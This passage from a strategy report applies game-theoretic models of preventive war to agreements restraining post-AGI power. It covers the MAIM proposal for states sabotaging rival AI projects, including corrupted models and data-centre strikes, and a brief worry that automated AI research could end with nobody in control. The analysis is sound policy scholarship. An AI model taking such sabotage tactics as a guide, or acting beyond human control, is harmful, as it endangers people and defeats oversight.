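Offensive weapons might also make wars more likely to end in total victory or defeat and less likely to end in small changes of territory. Fearon points out that this can make war less attractive, because a government that cares most about survival will be reluctant to risk total defeat.

But reducing what an attacker loses is much more dangerous when power is about to shift. In the version of Powell's model where each side bears its own losses, peace between patient states can survive a shift as large as the sum of what each would lose by attacking. If cheap drones cut that loss from 0.1 to 0.02 for each side, the largest shift that peace can survive falls from 0.20 to 0.04. For two equal states with m = 1, the largest lead that peace can survive falls from 133 per cent to 17 per cent.

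## Is restraint safer when preventive war is cheap or when it is ruinous?

In Powell's models, peace is harder to keep when B would lose little by attacking before A's power grows. But in those models neither state chooses whether A's power grows. Under a restraint agreement, A would have to choose to build something it had promised not to build, and it might be deterred if B could easily attack. The members of an agreement might therefore want attackers to lose little in a preventive war, so that they could stop anyone who cheated. Or they might want preventive war to be so ruinous that nobody would start one even if somebody cheated.

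### Threatening war to stop a build-up

Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) argues that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investment. If B can see A's decision to arm and would rather fight than live with the result, A knows that arming will bring war instead of more power. So A doesn't arm, and B never has to carry out its threat. Under Powell's condition for patient states, the threat works only if arming would raise A's chance of winning by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stake that war would destroy. B can therefore deter almost any build-up if war would destroy 2 per cent of the stake, but if war would destroy a third, A can raise its chance of winning by 0.5 before B would fight.

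In this theory, war becomes possible when B can't see what A is doing. A may try to arm in secret and present B with a fait accompli. B knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly on such a suspicion and found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

Suppose a secret build-up would move 20 per cent of the stake from B to A if A completed it, and A would lose 2 per cent by trying. If B strikes, the build-up fails and each side loses the amount in the first column below. The second column shows the chance of detection needed to deter A if B attacks only when it has proof. The last column shows how likely B must think a build-up is before attacking without proof becomes its better choice. This is a much simplified version of Debs and Monteiro's argument, with numbers invented for this report.

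| Cost of a strike to each side | Chance of detection needed to deter A | Suspicion at which B attacks without proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the stake | 82% | 10% |
| 10% | 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 26%, if A believes the threat | B never attacks |

If a strike would do little damage to either side, A can easily believe that B would carry it out. But A would lose so little by being caught that B needs very good intelligence to deter A. If a strike would make each side lose half the stake, poor intelligence would be enough, provided A believed the threat. A has no reason to believe it, because B would be giving up 50 per cent of the stake to avoid losing 20 per cent.

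Cheap strikes also endanger states that keep their promises. Suppose B has an even chance of detecting a build-up. If B never attacked without proof, A would always arm, and if A always armed, B would always attack, so each has to act unpredictably. When strikes cost 2 per cent, B attacks about 80 per cent of the time, and four in five of its attacks come when A isn't arming. When strikes cost 10 per cent, B attacks 73 per cent of the time, and about a quarter of its attacks come when A isn't arming. The cheap strikes still destroy less on average, 3 per cent of the stake compared with 15.

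Several states enforcing an agreement together could lose less from a strike than the cheat would. If the cheat lost 10 per cent and the enforcers only 2, a 60 per cent chance of detection would deter cheating. But the enforcers would still attack if they thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a state was cheating, and a mistaken attack would do the victim five times as much harm as in the first row.

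Other kinds of uncertainty can make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that estimate future power shifts from past and present capabilities and keep revising their estimates. These states fight less often than states that know exactly how power will shift. They are unsure how far power will shift, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's model, states are unsure whether a rival is secretly arming.

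### Limits that a rising state accepts

A rising state can also limit its own growth. In the model in *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011), war never happens if the two states can bargain over the resources that decide who would win a war, as well as over territory. This holds however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. If the rising state gives up capabilities now, it can't make large demands later, so the other state doesn't have to trust its promises.

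Governments have practiced this kind of restraint. In the eighteenth century, the French foreign minister Choiseul kept France's navy at about two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets, which involved destroying 15 finished ships and 11 unfinished ones. Those limits lasted only until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it was leaving. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 put French and German coal and steel under a common authority. The authority could not physically enforce its rules, but its monitoring would have given France early warning of German rearmament.

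The more a war would destroy, the less the rising state, A, has to give up. If war would destroy 2 per cent of what is at stake, A must limit the rise in its chance of winning to about 0.02, and inspectors must be able to measure A's strength that precisely. If war would destroy 20 per cent, A can let its chance rise by up to 0.25, so a moderate error by the inspectors matters less.

Chadefaux also explains when such bargains fail. Some capabilities can't be acquired in part. For example, a state can't offer to stop halfway to its first nuclear weapon. Others make a country richer as well as stronger, so limiting them means giving up wealth. He doubts that China would slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbours. Limiting computers could pose the same problem, because the same machines might design both medicines and weapons. A bargain can also fail if the rising state cares less about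 the future than its rival does, because it will refuse to give up much today for peace later.

A state also can't hand back knowledge. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because skill and morale win wars only in combination with material strength. On this view, a restraint agreement could limit chips even if it couldn't limit ideas. But the limit would weaken if better algorithms let states do more with the chips they were allowed.

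### When better strikes embolden a rival

Schram argues in *Hassling* (2021) that preventive strikes can also avert a larger war. If a rising state's growth rules out every peaceful bargain, a few strikes may slow it enough to make a bargain possible again. *Hassling as Money Burning* adds that destructive low-level fighting can prevent a big war even if it achieves nothing else. If the fighting would continue after a big war, the winner would gain less, so the declining state has less reason to start one.

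Schram's *When Deterrence Fails* (2020) explains how being good at such attacks can backfire. A chooses how large a build-up to attempt. B can accept it, go to war or use strikes to reduce it. Reducing A's future chance of winning by h costs B h²/F, so each further reduction costs more than the last, and F measures how good B's strikes are. The largest build-up that B will answer with strikes instead of war is then

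combined costs of war + F/4.

The better B's strikes, the more A can build without provoking a war. If A knew F exactly, it would build up to that limit, and B would end up no better off than if it had gone to war, however good B's strikes were. B benefits from its strikes only when A is unsure how good they are and holds back to be safe.

This example puts invented numbers into Schram's formulas. A war would cost the two sides 0.2 in total, and A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B's strikes are good (F = 0.25) and a 20 per cent chance that they are poor (F = 0.10). A's best choice is a build-up of 0.225, because B would not go to war over this even if its strikes were poor. Then B acquires better weapons that everyone can see, and the two possible values of F rise to 0.40 and 0.20. The safe build-up is now 0.25, but A does better by attempting 0.30 and accepting a 20 per cent chance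 of war. B now never does better than it would by going to war, and if its strikes are good it is worse off than before it had the new weapons.

Schram thinks something like this may have happened to the United States. In 1998, after Iraq turned away weapons inspectors, American forces bombed Iraqi weapons sites for four days. Saddam Hussein may have expected more limited bombing if he kept defying the inspectors, and gambled that he would not face an invasion. On this account, being good at limited strikes weakened the American threat of war. The exception is a state that can reliably destroy a programme with almost no harm to itself, because its rivals might not bother to start one. Schram notes that this is hard to achieve, since rivals may accept huge losses or find countermeasures.

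In Schram's model, B already sees A's build-up perfectly, so better inspections would not solve the problem. Inspections show B what A is doing, but A also needs to know how B will respond. Members of a restraint agreement would therefore have to agree on penalties as well as inspections, and credibly threaten to go beyond limited strikes if those failed.

### Deterring AI projects by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of this kind for AI, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none would try. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a standoff may arise by default, and describes an escalation ladder from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction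 of data centres or chip supply chains.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, most want to deter AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves. They think such research could turn a small lead into a dominant one, or end with nobody in control of the result. In their proposal, a state would respond to early signs of such research with mild sabotage and save severe sabotage for a rival that refused to stop.

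Critics doubt that anyone could tell when a rival had gone too far. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because nobody could mistake a nuclear attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* compares the proposal with standard conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to harm whoever crosses it, and concludes that it does not yet meet them. Mazarr of RAND fears in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, ready to start a war on ambiguous evidence.

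Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to find out how destructive it would have to be. States could also make their red lines clearer over time through talks and inspections. But the American threat works partly because a nuclear response would be so terrible that no sensible government wants to risk provoking one. A state that risked only a damaged data centre might be willing to test a vague red line.

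Another objection is that sabotage does too little harm to a cheat to deter it. Critics quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja say that the victim loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would have lost by obeying. In the invented example above, if B's strike stopped the build-up but did A no other harm, B would need a 90 per cent chance of detecting the build-up to deter A. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined cheat would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow its research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. If protection raised A's cost of trying from 2 to 8 per cent of the stake, a 60 per cent chance of detection would be enough, assuming that B's strike would still work against the protected project.

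Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could carry out the larger attacks, since hitting hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland would take nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer an outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja think a series of smaller steps gives such a country an alternative to war. Schram's result is a reason for caution, because a rival that expects the smaller steps may build more.

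Timing is the hardest problem. David Abecassis, another critic they quote, thinks automated AI research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. Mazarr worries that the first state to reach superintelligence could block any attack, but he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields. If he is right, a rival has plenty of time to respond but never sees an obvious moment to do so. MAIM works best when progress is fast enough to justify an attack but slow enough to leave time for one.

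### Resilience and assurance instead of sabotage

Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants better intelligence on AI progress, enough investment that neither country falls far behind, and above all resilience, which means dispersing and protecting AI facilities and preparing society for attacks and accidents. He argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when both sides were safe because neither could hope to gain from a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by preemption instead of retaliation, but don't think this is a flaw.

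The two proposals conflict over defences. Hendrycks and Khoja don't want states to protect their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, since their system depends on everyone staying vulnerable, while Mazarr wants the projects protected. Protection would spare an innocent state from a mistaken attack, but it would also shield a cheat, so the other members of a restraint agreement would need another way to penalise cheating. Mazarr's plan is also meant for rivals that keep developing AI. A pledge not to attack may reassure a state that is keeping up, but it does little to reassure one that expects to fall behind. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem.

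States might learn more about each other's intentions through milder pressure. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising state shares its interests. In the model, limited containment, short of war, gives the rising state less reason to fake cooperation, so its cooperation is better evidence that the two states' interests are compatible.

### Making sure that war stays ruinous

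By contrast, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which came out of the SALT arms talks, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against missiles. Each could protect two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept the defences around Moscow. The United States chose a missile base in North Dakota and shut its system down in 1976.

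Both countries stayed open to retaliation, so neither could expect to survive a later war unharmed. The Soviet nuclear stockpile more than doubled between 1972 and the mid-1980s, which alarmed many Americans, but the United States did not attack. Powell's formula would predict this restraint for a war that destroys at least half the stake. But the treaty is weak evidence that states will give up valuable defences, because many people doubted that missile defences would work well.

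The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty dealt with equipment that was hard to hide. A nationwide defence needed huge radars, which took years to build and showed up in satellite photographs. In 1983 the United States found one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The American government complained for years, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty. The United States could argue for that long without much danger because one radar did little to protect the Soviet Union from thousands of warheads. Limits on post-AGI defences would be harder to check if they consisted mostly of software and of drones from ordinary factories.

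The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Russia later presented its nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo as answers to American missile defences.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested in a laboratory whether people attack less when fighting costs more. In their game, one player offers the other a division of a prize, and the other either accepts or fights. They then play a second round in which the first player, the rising power, is more likely to win a fight. High costs of fighting almost eliminated preventive wars, but only when the rising player's first offer was large enough. Communication and repeated play also reduced fighting. Participants risked only money, so the results are weak evidence of how leaders would behave if their country's survival were at stake.

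### The dangers of relying on ruin

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. States that rely on the fear of ruin face risks like this, and may be unable to remove them without weakening the fear. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* argues that peace between nuclear powers depends on the possibility that a conventional war will escalate without anyone intending it. If states could be certain of keeping a war conventional, their nuclear arsenals would not stop them from fighting one.

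That possibility doesn't prevent all smaller wars. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied Indian positions in the mountains near Kargil. India fought to retake them but kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control in Kashmir. A state can also use its nuclear weapons to deter a response to gradual gains. If A broke an agreement in ten steps that each took 2 per cent of the stake from B, B would never have a reason to start a war that destroyed half of the stake.

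B's threat of full-scale war against a cheat is therefore hard to believe, but B could threaten a crisis that might lead to one. If a crisis has a 4 per cent chance of a war that destroys half the stake, each side loses 2 per cent of the stake on average, the same as in the cheap strike in the earlier table. In that example, B would accept up to a 40 per cent chance of such a war if taking the risk were sure to stop a build-up that would lose it 20 per cent. But B would also risk its own survival every time it enforced the agreement this way.

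### What it costs to stand guard

States also have to pay for deterrence, and in Powell's model this spending can cause war by itself if it exceeds what a war would destroy. Lower spending still reduces the size of the power shift that peace can survive.

If the two states together spend a share s of their resources on deterrence in every period, adding this cost to Powell's condition for patient states gives a tolerable shift of

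(d − s)/(1 − d),

a result that Powell does not state himself. If war would destroy 5 per cent of the stake and the two states spend 3 per cent on deterrence, the tolerable shift falls from 0.05 to 0.02. If war would destroy half, the same spending lowers it only from 1.00 to 0.94, and no shift between equals could reach that.

The cost of standing guard is therefore mainly a problem when war does little damage. It may also be higher then, because members of an agreement that relies on low-damage strikes need excellent intelligence and forces that are always ready. Post-AGI states might be able to automate the watching, which would reduce s, but automated forces might also reduce d.

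When Eisenhower worried in 1953 about the cost of an endless armed peace, the United States was spending about 14 per cent of its output on defence. If the Soviet Union spent a similar share, the formula favours war only if the war would have permanently destroyed less than about 14 per cent of what the two countries had. That was conceivable with the arsenals of the time, but much harder to believe ten years later. The formula also assumes that the winner could disarm, but the winner would probably have had to occupy an enormous hostile country.

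### Rare ruin or frequent damage

Suppose a restraint agreement based on the fear of ruin has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of breaking down into a war that destroys half the stake, while an agreement based on strikes that do little damage has a 5 per cent chance each year of a war that destroys 2 per cent. Both chances are invented. The average loss in each case is 0.1 per cent a year. In the table, every war permanently destroys the given share of whatever is left.

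| Over 100 years | Rare, ruinous wars | Frequent, small wars |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one war | 18% | 99% |
| Average share of the stake left | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of losing half or more | 18% | Practically zero |

A government that cared only about the average loss would see no difference between the small wars and the ruinous ones, but most people would think the ruinous ones worse, because losing half of everything is more than 25 times as bad as losing a fiftieth. If halving what a country has is as bad as doubling it is good, the ruinous wars are 37 per cent worse on average. The gap is wider for people who think the value of extra wealth falls faster than that as a country gets richer. The ruinous wars would also kill people in countries that never joined the agreement, and might leave nobody able to resume the deliberation that the agreement was meant to protect.

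Someone could still reasonably prefer the rare, ruinous wars. With them, there is an 82 per cent chance that nobody dies in a war for a century, while the small strikes make it almost certain that people will, many of them in countries that broke no promise. About five small wars in a century might also destroy the trust on which the agreement depends, because a government that had just bombed another by mistake would find it hard to persuade the victim to keep holding back.

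The choice depends heavily on whether small wars stay small. If one in 25 grew into a war that destroyed half the stake, the agreement that relied on low-damage strikes would have the same 0.2 per cent yearly chance of ruin as the other agreement, and it would also bring small wars. If only one in a thousand did, escalation would add little loss, and the agreement that relied on low-damage strikes would look safer to anyone who mainly wanted to avoid ruin.

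Nobody can measure these chances well, especially the risk of ruin. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 without fighting a nuclear war. If the yearly chance of one had been 0.2 per cent, they would have had an 86 per cent chance of avoiding one until now. With a yearly chance five times as high, 1 per cent, they would still have had a 46 per cent chance. States that relied on strikes that did limited damage would probably know within a few decades whether wars were more common or more destructive than they had expected, and could change the agreement, whereas those that relied on the fear of ruin might get no warning before the war itself.
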